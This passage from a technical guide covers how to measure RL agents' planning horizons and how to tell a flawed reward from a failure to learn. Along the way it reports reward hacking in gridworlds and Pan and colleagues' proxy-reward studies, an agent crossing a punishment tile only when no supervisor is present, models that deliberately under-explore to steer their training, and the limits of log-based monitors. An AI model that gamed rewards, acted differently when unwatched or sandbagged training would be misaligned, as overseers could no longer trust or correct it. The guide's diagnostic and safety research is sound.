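Other things can move the switch, most importantly an expected risk that the later reward won't come. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) treats a discount function as the probability that a reward is still available after a given time. A constant risk of losing the reward then has the same effect as a constant discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an expected 9% chance of losing the later reward at each step, a policy multiplies the reward's value by 0.99 × 0.91, or about 0.90, per step, so it switches at 7 steps instead of 69.

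A policy could learn in training that later rewards may not arrive, for instance if a step limit cut off many of its episodes. To check, the tester can guarantee the later reward and see whether the policy waits longer. The tester can state the guarantee in a language-model agent's prompt, but a policy without memory may keep acting on the risk it learned in training.

Doubt can also make choices inconsistent over time. If the risk is constant but the agent doesn't know how large it is, every step the reward survives is evidence that the risk is low. Schultheis and colleagues show that the value of a reward then falls steeply at first and more slowly later:

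$$S(t) = \frac{1}{(1 + t/\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the agent's initial belief about the risk. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, a reward of 2 after 12 steps is worth 0.91, so the agent takes 1 now. If the tester postpones both rewards by 10 steps, the smaller one is worth 0.50 and the larger 0.63, so the agent prefers to wait. A constant discount factor never produces such a reversal. It is therefore worth adding the same delay to both options, because if the choice changes, no single discount factor describes the policy.

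The later reward should require nothing but waiting. If the policy has to carry out $d$ steps correctly to earn it and gets each step right 95% of the time, a discount factor of 0.99 acts like one of 0.94, and the policy switches to the sooner reward at 12 steps. A checkpoint that had only started making more mistakes would then look short-sighted. Taking the sooner reward also shouldn't let the policy start the next round earlier, because waiting would then delay the rewards from later rounds.

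### Asking language models about money

Most choice tests for language models involve payments. *EconEvals* (2025) has a model choose for a user between $100 now and some other amount later. It repeats each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repeats, and derives an implied interest rate if the answers are consistent enough. A separate check gives the interest rate in the prompt to test whether the model can do the calculation.

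The range of the questions limits what a test can detect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) uses eight questions, each a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week that ranges from 20 cents down to 13. A model that always takes the sooner payment has a weekly discount factor below about 0.87, but the test can't show how far below, so two checkpoints with factors of 0.8 and 0.5 would give the same eight answers.

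Many models also lack a stable preference to measure. A model with a stable preference should become more willing to wait as the later payment grows or the delay shrinks. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. A discount factor fitted to such answers has little meaning.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average can be badly misleading. On a standard 27-question test, language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people, which suggests patience. The researchers then gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 960 investment questions, offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the user needed the money within one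 to five years, the model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, even though only the six-month option would pay out in time.

The model was mostly choosing by an option's position in the list, although that result looks like indifference. Testers who swap the order therefore need to report the results for each order separately, because an average can hide a strong preference for the first option. Some leading commercial models chose a deliverable option 95–100% of the time, so this failure is not universal.

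Even consistent answers about money are weak evidence of how far ahead an agent plans, because a model can give patient financial advice and still rush its own work. A choice within the agent's task is better evidence, such as whether a coding agent applies a quick patch that passes one test immediately or makes a slower repair that passes three tests later.

### Fitting a planner to recorded behaviour

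If only records of ordinary behaviour are available, a tester can build a planner with an adjustable horizon and find the setting that best predicts the recorded choices. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ to a planner that looks $h$ steps ahead. A common assumption is that the policy chooses $a$ with probability

$$P_h(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_h(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_h(s,b)}}$$

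where a low $\beta$ means that the choices are noisy. The best estimate is the combination of $h$ and $\beta$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

The noise parameter matters because random mistakes can look like short-sightedness. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* compares older and younger adults and reports depth separately from noise. Older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead. Both groups planned further when the task allowed more actions in a row, so a policy's estimated depth on one task may not carry over to a longer one.

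The fitted planner must also be able to look far enough ahead. In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018) studied a ten-round trust game between two players. Earlier analyses had looked only two rounds ahead because looking further took too much computation, so they could not have detected a longer horizon. Hula and colleagues made longer horizons practical by randomly sampling possible futures. Their planner has separate parameters for how far a player looks ahead, how much the player dislikes unequal outcomes and how deeply the player models the partner.

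The most thorough work of this kind studies people playing four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) fitted a planner that scores positions by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and searches the most promising continuations. Like people, it sometimes misses a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the line of best moves the planner finds. The planner predicted 41% of the moves not used to fit it, in a game where a player usually has many empty squares to choose from.

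Over five practice sessions, players' estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. In another experiment, players with more time per move planned more deeply but did not play better, because they also overlooked more patterns. A score can therefore stay level while planning depth changes.

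The estimates that individual players plan four to six moves ahead need some caution. Noise builds up along each line of play, so the planner's later moves are only loosely planned. The planner also often keeps searching after its decision has settled, which inflates the estimated depth. Differences in depth between players or sessions are more reliable than the absolute figures.

### Language models that write plans they do not use

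In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to language models. They ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 models, mostly from 2025, and used another model to convert the reasoning text of 14 of them into trees of the moves they considered. The deepest line in each tree averaged 1.0 to 3.5 moves, depending on the model. This is shallower than the human estimates, but people's trees came from a fitted planner rather than from reasoning text.

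Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper moves affected the final choice. One fitted planner judged each candidate move by the position immediately after it. Another worked back from the ends of the written tree, assuming each side would choose its best reply. The short-sighted planner predicted the moves better for every language model with enough data. When only one of the two was right, it was the short-sighted planner 1,236 times and the other 512 times. A third planner had an adjustable weight for everything beyond the first move, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero.

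They also checked that the method could have found deep planning. They generated artificial choices from each planner, then fitted both planners to each set. For 12 of 13 language models, this identified the correct planner whichever one had generated the choices. The exception had only 211 usable moves, which suggests that the method can fail on small samples. With a more general way of scoring positions, the weight on deeper moves was still zero for ten models, but it rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three. It is therefore safer to call the models mostly short-sighted than entirely short-sighted.

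A tester who measured only the length of the written look-ahead would have overestimated these models' planning horizons. But basing choices on shallow look-ahead is not necessarily a defect, because a model that predicts distant positions badly may do better to ignore them.

### Why horizon and reward are hard to separate

The same behaviour can come from a short horizon with one reward function or a long horizon with another. Suppose a policy will wait six steps, but not seven, for a second reward instead of taking the first one now. A discount factor of 0.9 explains this if the policy values the second reward twice as much as the first. An analyst who assumed a discount factor of 0.99 would conclude that it values the second reward only about 7% more.

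Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, runs into this problem whenever it assumes the wrong discount factor. In the extreme case, the horizon can't be inferred from behaviour at all. Suppose a far-sighted planner always picks the action with the highest long-run value, $Q(s,a)$. A second policy that maximises only its immediate reward, but whose reward is $Q(s,a)$, makes the same choice in every situation, so no amount of data from that environment can distinguish the two.

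Changing the environment can distinguish a policy that plans ahead from one that responds only to immediate reward. If the tester blocks a route five steps ahead and tells both policies about it, the planner recalculates and may change its first move. The other policy keeps the same first move because its immediate reward has not changed. This difference matters in deployment, where distant consequences may change without any retraining.

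Fitted game models have the same weakness, because a good way of scoring positions can stand in for deep search. A chess player who recognises a weak king position needn't calculate the attack. van Opheusden and colleagues found that their method could distinguish search depth from the weights of the patterns in their model, but they could not rule out that it confused depth with patterns they had left out. Chen and colleagues' second scoring method addresses the same problem.

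A known reward removes most of the problem, because only the horizon is left to estimate. The tester can set the reward in a test environment, but must still check that the policy values it as intended. One way is to offer a choice between 1 for certain and 2 with probability $p$, both delivered immediately. A policy that maximises expected reward and values 2 twice as much as 1 switches to the gamble at $p = 0.5$. If two checkpoints both switch there, but one waits 69 steps for the doubled reward and the other only 7, the difference comes from the horizon or from uncertainty about whether the reward will arrive, not from the value of the reward.

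### Comparing a policy with planners of known depth

With a simulator, a tester can run planners that look one, two or three steps ahead on the same tasks as the policy. The comparison is useful only where these planners choose differently. If a policy usually solves puzzles that need three steps of look-ahead but fails those that need four, its horizon on that kind of puzzle is about three steps.

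Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, used this approach to study why step-by-step reasoning fails on long tasks. Their agents answered questions by following links through a database of facts, for instance from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. Every database extract contained a valid path, so missing information could not cause a failure. They kept the language model the same and changed only the method for choosing links.

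The single-step method took the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept several partial paths but ranked them by the same immediate scores. Look-ahead tried short continuations before choosing. FLARE, the researchers' own method, searched three steps ahead by default, used the results to revise its estimates of earlier choices, and replanned after every move. The researchers also built traps, which are links that score well immediately but lead away from the answer.

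| | Single step | Beam search | Look-ahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls for the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step at which the first mistake comes | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovers after that mistake | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps more often than the single-step method, although it answered more questions correctly overall. Considering more paths does not improve the first step if the method ranks them by short-term scores.

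The researchers then forced the first move. The methods performed about equally when they had to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when they had to start with a trap. Most of the damage therefore comes from the first choice. Testers can also use forced first moves to distinguish a short horizon from a lack of skill, much like Zhou and Li's test with supplied openings.

Wang and colleagues also prove that looking a few steps ahead may not be enough. If a task has $H$ steps, the largest reward on one step is $R_{\max}$ and the planner looks $k$ steps ahead, there are tasks on which it falls short of the best possible total by at least

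$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a 20-step task, the loss can reach nine times the largest reward for $k = 1$, four times for $k = 3$ and one times for $k = 9$. These tasks repeatedly place the important reward just beyond the planner's view, so the formula describes a worst case, not typical performance.

The paper's broader claim that reasoning cannot amount to planning is less convincing. It treats reasoning as choosing the best-looking next step, but training can make that judgement reflect long-run value. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes chores, a model trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a prompted agent using FLARE's explicit look-ahead. The trained policy did almost as well, so the lack of a visible search doesn't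 prove that a policy's horizon is short.

### A test must need the depth it measures

A policy can lose its ability to look ahead without its score changing if the test never required that ability. In *AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), for example, a simulated robot pours liquids, and its beliefs, such as which cup is fullest, can go out of date. When it detects that a belief may be out of date, it can check the belief, undo actions that relied on it or carry on.

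On Liu and colleagues' harder pouring benchmark, planners that looked one and two steps ahead tied in 4,599 of 4,600 episodes. This could mean deeper planning is useless or the benchmark doesn't need it. To find out which, they built small problems in which exactly one of several beliefs was wrong. The cost was 4 for leaving the fault uncorrected and about 2 for undoing the affected action. The table gives each planner's expected cost, so lower is better.

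| Beliefs | Most checks needed | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3.396 | 3.248 | 3.248 | 3.248 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.000 | 3.679 | 3.484 | 3.484 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 3.815 | 3.594 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 3.750 |

The costs explain the last row. With six beliefs, each check costs about 0.55, and finding the fault saves about 2. A plan that stops after three checks finds the fault half the time, so it saves about 1.0 on average, but its checks cost 1.4 on average. A plan of up to five checks always identifies the fault, because five negative results leave only one possibility. It saves about 2 and costs 1.8 on average, so it is worthwhile. But a planner that looks only three steps ahead can't evaluate the longer plan, so it doesn't make even the first check.

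This test cannot distinguish two steps of look-ahead from full planning when there are three beliefs, or one step from three when there are six. A good test therefore includes problems of several depths. The choice of measure also matters. With six beliefs, full planning lowered the cost by only 6%, but it corrected the fault every time, while the other three planners never did.

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes another task that test designers could copy. People had to collect gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem works in some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to plan up to eight gems ahead. The puzzles where going to the nearest gem works are a useful control. If a new checkpoint does worse on those too, it has probably become noisier or less skilled, and its failures on the deeper puzzles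 are weak evidence about its horizon.

### Looking for plans inside the model

Behavioural tests show whether distant consequences affect a choice, but not how. A tester who can also modify the policy's reasoning or internal activity can check whether doing so changes its action.

Editing the reasoning text requires only a model that can continue from the edited version. Chen and colleagues removed passages from the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Removing all the analysis of the chosen move changed the decision in 32–60% of turns, while removing the longest analysis of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2%. When they then restored only the paragraphs that simulated no move beyond the candidate itself, the decision changed in 2.5–4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered that by at most 2.1 percentage points.

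This supports their conclusion that the models mostly ignored their own look-ahead, but the test could miss cases where they used it. A paragraph that simply calls a move the strongest would count as shallow, even if the model had reached that verdict through deep analysis that was no longer needed once the verdict was written. A stricter test would delete the deep analysis and everything after it, then have the model write a new verdict.

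Researchers who have access to a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can test for planning more directly. They usually train a probe, a small model that predicts something from those activations. Researchers have used probes to look for future moves in networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. If a probe can predict the network's move three turns ahead, the activations contain information about that move. But the network might not use this information, and a powerful probe might compute the move from the current position.

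Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compress a model's activations before and after a point in the text into short codes, then measure how much one code reveals about the other. This avoids training a probe to predict the answer. The model's state before it wrote held information mostly about the next token in tasks that depended mainly on local grammar, but the information reached further ahead in tasks that required a longer plan. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them slightly less short-sighted.

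The absolute numbers mean little because they depend on how the codes are built. The rate at which the information fades with distance is therefore a better basis for comparing two checkpoints than its overall level. The measure also shows only that the information is present, not that it affects the model's actions.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It counts a model as planning for a later word only if two conditions hold. First, an internal feature must represent that word before the model writes it. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next word and at least one word in between, and must make the planned word disappear.

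Earlier work had found this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before starting the line, and suppressing the "rabbit" feature made it write a different line ending in "habit". Nainani and colleagues gave the same task to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It also found a rhyme, so the finished lines alone would not have shown whether it had planned. But features for the rhyming word affected the output only at the last moment, so it was improvising.

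On programming tasks, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma planned in some places and improvised in others. The base model solved the improvised cases but did worse on those that involved planning, which suggests that instruction tuning improved the model's planning. But the comparison favours the tuned model, because the researchers selected tasks that it could solve. Choosing a word several tokens in advance is also different from giving weight to a reward several actions away, so this kind of planning does not show that an agent has a long horizon in its task.

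A tester should intervene on a model's activations as well as probe them, because a probe can find information that doesn't guide the model's decisions. In the Qwen model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied, the short-term or long-term preference was easiest to read at layer 26, where a probe was 99.2% accurate. Pushing the activations towards long-term thinking worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by up to 3.4. The model also represented time spans in order, from seconds to centuries, yet it picked investments that would pay out years after the deadline.

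### Comparing two checkpoints

It makes sense to first compare a trained policy with its reference policy on tests where the reward is known and the required depth is fixed by design. A tester needs about 290 puzzles per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the trap rate from 20% to 30%. Comparing the policies puzzle by puzzle usually reduces that number.

The combination of results narrows down the cause:

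| Change from the reference policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It switches to the sooner reward earlier, even when the later one is guaranteed, and a larger later reward makes it wait longer | It gives later rewards less weight |
| It switches earlier only when the later reward could be lost | It has more doubt about delivery |
| It switches at the same delay however large the later reward is | It does not look beyond that point |
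| It falls for more traps, but succeeds after the right first step | It can carry out the plan but does not choose it |
| It fails even after the right first step, or on one-step puzzles | It has lost skill or become noisier |
| It writes as much look-ahead as before, but changing distant consequences no longer changes its action | It has stopped using its plans |

Fitting a planner to ordinary behaviour can check whether the difference in planning depth also appears outside the specially built tests. The fit should allow each checkpoint its own noise level and way of scoring positions, or changes in these will look like changes in depth. Fitting the planner to simulated choices from planners of known depth shows whether there is enough data to detect the difference.

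Internal tests are most useful when the two checkpoints behave alike but the tester suspects that one relies on stored habits. If suppressing a representation of a later step changes the reference policy's action but not the trained policy's, the trained policy may no longer use that plan. Training could also have moved the plan to a different part of the network, so the tester should search the trained network again rather than reuse the location from the reference policy.

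A shorter horizon is harmful only if it leads to worse choices in deployment, so the delays in the test should match those in the agent's work. If a coding agent's mistakes usually show up within 20 steps, a fall in the switching point from 138 steps to 69 may not matter, but a fall from 30 to 7 probably does. To measure the harm, one can run both checkpoints on a sample of real tasks and follow each run until the consequences of its choices are clear.

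## Telling a flawed reward from a failure to learn

A policy that has dropped a useful option, or stopped planning for late consequences, may have learned the behaviour that earns the most reward. More training will then only reinforce that behaviour, and someone has to change the reward. But training may instead have failed to reach the best policy for that reward, in which case the reward can stay as it is and the policy needs more exploration or better examples. The policy can behave identically in both cases, so watching it isn't enough to tell which has happened.

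### Diving into a pit for two different reasons

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows this with a Q-learning agent that starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal is eight steps away in the opposite corner, while two pits are only four steps away. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the episode. The reward is normally 10 for the goal, −10 for a pit, and −0.1 for any step that doesn't end the episode. Jueng changed the reward for a pit to 5, then to 20. In both versions, the agent entered a pit in all ten training runs.

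Jueng then computed the best possible policy for each version. On a grid this small, a program can do so exactly by value iteration, which updates the value of every square from its neighbours' values until nothing changes. The value of ending the episode on step $n$ with a final reward of $R$ is

$$\gamma^{\,n-1}R \;-\; 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^{\,n-1}}{1-\gamma}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. For the goal, this gives 6.38.

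| Pit reward | Value of the goal | Value of a pit | Best policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6.38 | −8.86 | Goal | Goal |
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Goal | Pit |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Pit | Pit |

The best policy is to walk to the goal until the pit reward passes 7.774, and to dive into a pit above that. With a pit reward of 20, the agent learned the optimal behavior, so the reward is flawed. With a pit reward of 5, it failed to learn the best policy and lost more than a third of the available value.

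Jueng at first misread the +5 result as reward hacking. The agent failed because the pits are closer than the goal and end the episode. All 600 episodes of each run ended in a pit, even though the agent moved at random 30% of the time, so it never learned the goal's value.

Giving a reward of 5 for the pit is still a mistake, and it made the pit attractive. But the pit isn't the best choice, so either restoring the penalty or exploring more should fix the behaviour. If the pit's reward were 20, more exploration would only confirm that the pit is the better choice.

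Whether diving is optimal also depends on the discount factor. If the pit reward is 5, diving becomes optimal when the discount factor falls below about 0.854. At 0.8, a pit is worth 2.32 and the goal 1.70, so an agent trained at 0.8 that dives is acting optimally for its training objective, and the remedy is a longer horizon. It therefore makes sense to compute the best policy twice, once with the training discount factor and once with one that reflects how much the designers care about later rewards.

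### When exploring more cannot help

Çağatan and Zhao (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, 2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of four worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each world has a written reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score for what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao attribute their models' failures to exploration, arguing that the models settle on the first rewarding strategy before they find a better one. The models failed in three of the worlds, but comparing the results with the best policy for the written reward supports this explanation in only one of them.

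In Boat Race, the agent should sail clockwise around a track. Entering an arrow tile clockwise earns 3 and every step costs 1. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrow tiles, so it earns 4, the same as stepping on and off a single arrow tile for eight steps. Either strategy earns at most 25 in a 50-step episode. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models went back and forth on one tile and earned about 22. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed proper laps without training on the task and earned 24.07.

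Çağatan and Zhao list a maximum of about 50, but that figure fits the original 100-step episodes. The models were already close to the correct maximum, so even if they had discovered laps, switching to them would have earned almost no extra reward.

The second world, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut across a punishment tile. The written reward subtracts 30 for crossing the tile only if a supervisor is present, which is the case in half the episodes, but the hidden score always subtracts 30. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that in an unsupervised episode the shortcut earns 47 in written reward and 17 in hidden score. The safe route is longer, so it must earn less than 47, and the shortcut therefore earns more written reward when no supervisor is present.

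A policy that always took the shortcut across the tile would average 32 in written reward and 17 in hidden score. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, so it must have avoided the tile in many supervised episodes. Its two scores differ by 15, as one would expect if it crossed the tile in every unsupervised episode. This model had come close to the best policy for a flawed reward. The 7-billion-parameter runs that learned anything reached only about 25 in written reward, so they also had a learning problem.

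The models' poor results in Island Navigation are a failure to learn, because the written reward and the hidden score are the same. Reaching the goal earns about 45, but most of the models walked into the water, which ends the episode and so avoids the penalty for further wandering. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model did find the goal.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encourage exploration and an entropy bonus, but none fixed the failures. This is unsurprising in Boat Race and Absent Supervisor, because more exploration would not find a safer policy that earned noticeably more reward. The Island Navigation result is more informative. A small entropy bonus changed nothing and a larger one made the model incoherent, so varying individual tokens is probably a poor way to find a different route.

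### When nobody can compute the optimum

Value iteration is impossible for a coding agent or a chatbot. The best substitute is to run the missing option and score it with the written reward. If it scores higher than the policy's usual behaviour, a better policy exists and training failed to produce it. A tester can have the reference policy, a script or a person carry out the option, or can supply the opening and let the trained policy continue, as Zhou and Li did with number puzzles.

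| Score of the missing option under the written reward | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the usual behaviour | Training fell short | More exploration, or examples of the option |
| About the same | The reward doesn't distinguish them | Reward variety, or replay saved solutions |
| Lower, but higher if later rewards count more | The horizon is too short | Raise the discount factor |
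| Lower in every case | The reward favours dropping it | Change the reward, if the true objective favours the option |

In the last case, the true objective may also favour dropping the option. Then the policy has simply become more efficient.

Finding one alternative that scores higher than the policy proves that training fell short. Failing to find one proves little, because the tester may have missed the same option as the policy, or tried a good strategy but executed it badly. A good strategy executed badly can score below a bad one executed well.

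A few quick checks help when nobody knows what the missing option is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests asking whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward, whether a scripted expert can solve the task and whether the reward arrives beyond the effective horizon. It also warns about safety filters that replace many different proposed actions with the same safe one. The policy's proposals then look varied in the logs while the system keeps executing the same action, so the logs should record both the proposed and the executed action.

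Retraining with one suspected cause removed gives stronger evidence. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai et al., 2026) proposes a benchmark based on this idea but has no results yet. In one of its worlds, an agent should cross a grid to reach treasures worth 10 but may settle for nearby ones worth 1. The paper lists four faults that could cause this: a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, a cap on rewards that makes all treasures look equally valuable, a large treasure that pays only 1.5, and a badly designed step penalty. With a discount factor of 0.3, the agent prefers a treasure worth 1 to a treasure worth 10 that is two steps farther away. If restoring 0.99 sends the agent across the grid, the short planning horizon was the problem. The paper plans to judge each diagnosis by how well the repaired agent performs, which is a sensible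 standard outside the benchmark too.

For language models, part of the optimum is often known. Their training usually includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for straying from a reference policy $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for that combined objective:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

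where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. Two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio, whatever $\beta$ is. If the reference policy splits its correct answers 60:40 between two methods and the trained one splits them 95:5, the objective didn't call for that change, and the learning process is responsible.

A small difference in reward can change this verdict. Suppose a bonus for brevity gives one of two methods 0.1 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies that method's probability relative to the other's by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.01$, it multiplies it by about 22,000, so the other method practically disappears, and the bonus is the cause. This is easy to check before training starts.

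Sinha and colleagues blame the standard objective itself for lost variety and think the penalty for straying from the reference policy only counteracts that loss. They propose dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more. The best policy then chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

A model may also under-explore on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this as strategically altering exploration during training to influence the outcome.

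### Why the training log is not enough

All of these tests need something that the training log doesn't contain. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in general, no monitor that uses only the log can be guaranteed to detect reward hacking. If the checker accepts an answer, the model gets the same reward and the same update whether the answer is right or wrong, so the log is identical in both cases. Any alarm computed from that log will go off in both cases or in neither.

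Someone has to bring in outside information, for instance by checking a sample of the accepted answers by hand. If 5% of accepted answers are hacks, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

Researchers can also build tasks with known answers. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) generates control problems with their optimal solutions, so testers can measure how far a policy falls short rather than only rank it against others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a language model applies a fixed set of rules to a case, and a program computes the correct decision and reasons for all 124,416 possible cases. The model trains on a deliberately weakened checker while the exact checker scores the same answers, which shows the step at which their scores start to diverge.

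Such tasks can show whether a training method tends to exploit weak checkers, but not whether a particular production reward has a weakness, because there is no exact version of that reward to compare it with.

### Pan and colleagues' nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) conducted an early systematic study of flawed rewards, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on a separate true reward.

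"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts flawed proxy rewards into three types. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with the wrong concept substitutes one quantity for another, such as average speed for commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity in too few places or over too short a time, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

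| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Does the true reward fall in larger models? | Is the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
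| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, four of them suddenly. Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four that used the wrong concept. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a flawed reward isn't always harmful.

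In the best-known case, a policy controls a car on a slip road, the other cars drive like people, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller policies merge onto the highway, which slows the other cars a little, while larger policies stop the car on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 20 might travel at 90 km/h. If it waits, the other 19 can travel at 100 km/h, and the average over all 20 is 95 km/h. Waiting raises the average speed, but it also raises the average commute time, because the stopped car never reaches its destination.

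By the optimal-policy test, the reward is at fault here. The smaller policies failed to find the best strategy for it, and this failure protected the passengers. When the reward is flawed, fixing a learning failure can do damage, so it is safer to repair the reward first.

Capabilities other than model size also mattered. In the traffic task, letting the policy control acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, although using larger models had not. A proxy that looks safe at one level of training may therefore fail with more training.

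Whether a policy's behavior in the insulin task counts as a failure depends on which objective is treated as the true one, and no test of the policy can decide that. Larger policies reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the viewpoint of a patient who can't afford the insulin and treated total cost as the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used an insulin simulator with health as the true objective and cost as the flawed proxy.

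Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents earned a high score by exploiting a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level while the game went on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates such bugs from flawed rewards because the repair is to fix the simulator rather than the reward, although it says the boundary is fuzzy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, classify cases by what the model exploits: surface features (such as length), shortcuts in its reasoning, the judge, or the environment. This complements the older scheme, which describes what the designers got wrong.

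### Why the change can be sudden

Pan and colleagues call the four sudden cases phase transitions. As the models grew, the policy switched to a different strategy and the true reward dropped sharply, with little warning in the earlier trend.

The gridworld shows how this can happen. Raising the pit reward from 7.7 to 7.8 increases the value of the best policy by only 0.02, but that policy now ends in a pit. If pits have a true reward of −10, the best policy's true value falls from 6.38 to −8.86. Two strategies can have nearly the same proxy reward and very different true rewards, so a small change in which one scores higher on the proxy can cause a large change in true reward. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the reward stayed fixed and the models changed, but switching from merging to stopping the car is a similarly abrupt change.

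They trained a limited number of policies, with parameter counts spanning two to four orders of magnitude, so neighbouring points on a graph could be far apart. A change that looks sudden might be gradual across the sizes they didn't test.

Sudden changes also occur within a single training run. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit a loophole, and uses a lightweight simulator to try to predict the onset before training. How often the starting model hacks helps predict the onset, but the training settings also affect it, and repeated runs with the same settings can have different onsets.

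A reward hack can spread steadily and still look sudden on a dashboard. Suppose a hack starts in 0.1% of attempts and its odds double every 10 steps. It reaches 6% of attempts by step 60 and 50% by step 100. A team that reads a few dozen attempts at step 60 may see one or two odd answers and ignore them. Searching a larger sample for known loopholes would give an earlier warning than waiting for the average score to change.

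### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Because the true reward is often unavailable, Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could spot bad policies without it. They gave the detector a trusted policy, meaning one that people had checked and found acceptable though not excellent. The detector runs the unknown policy, pauses at regular intervals, and compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in that situation. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M$ is their average, one measure of the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

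$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

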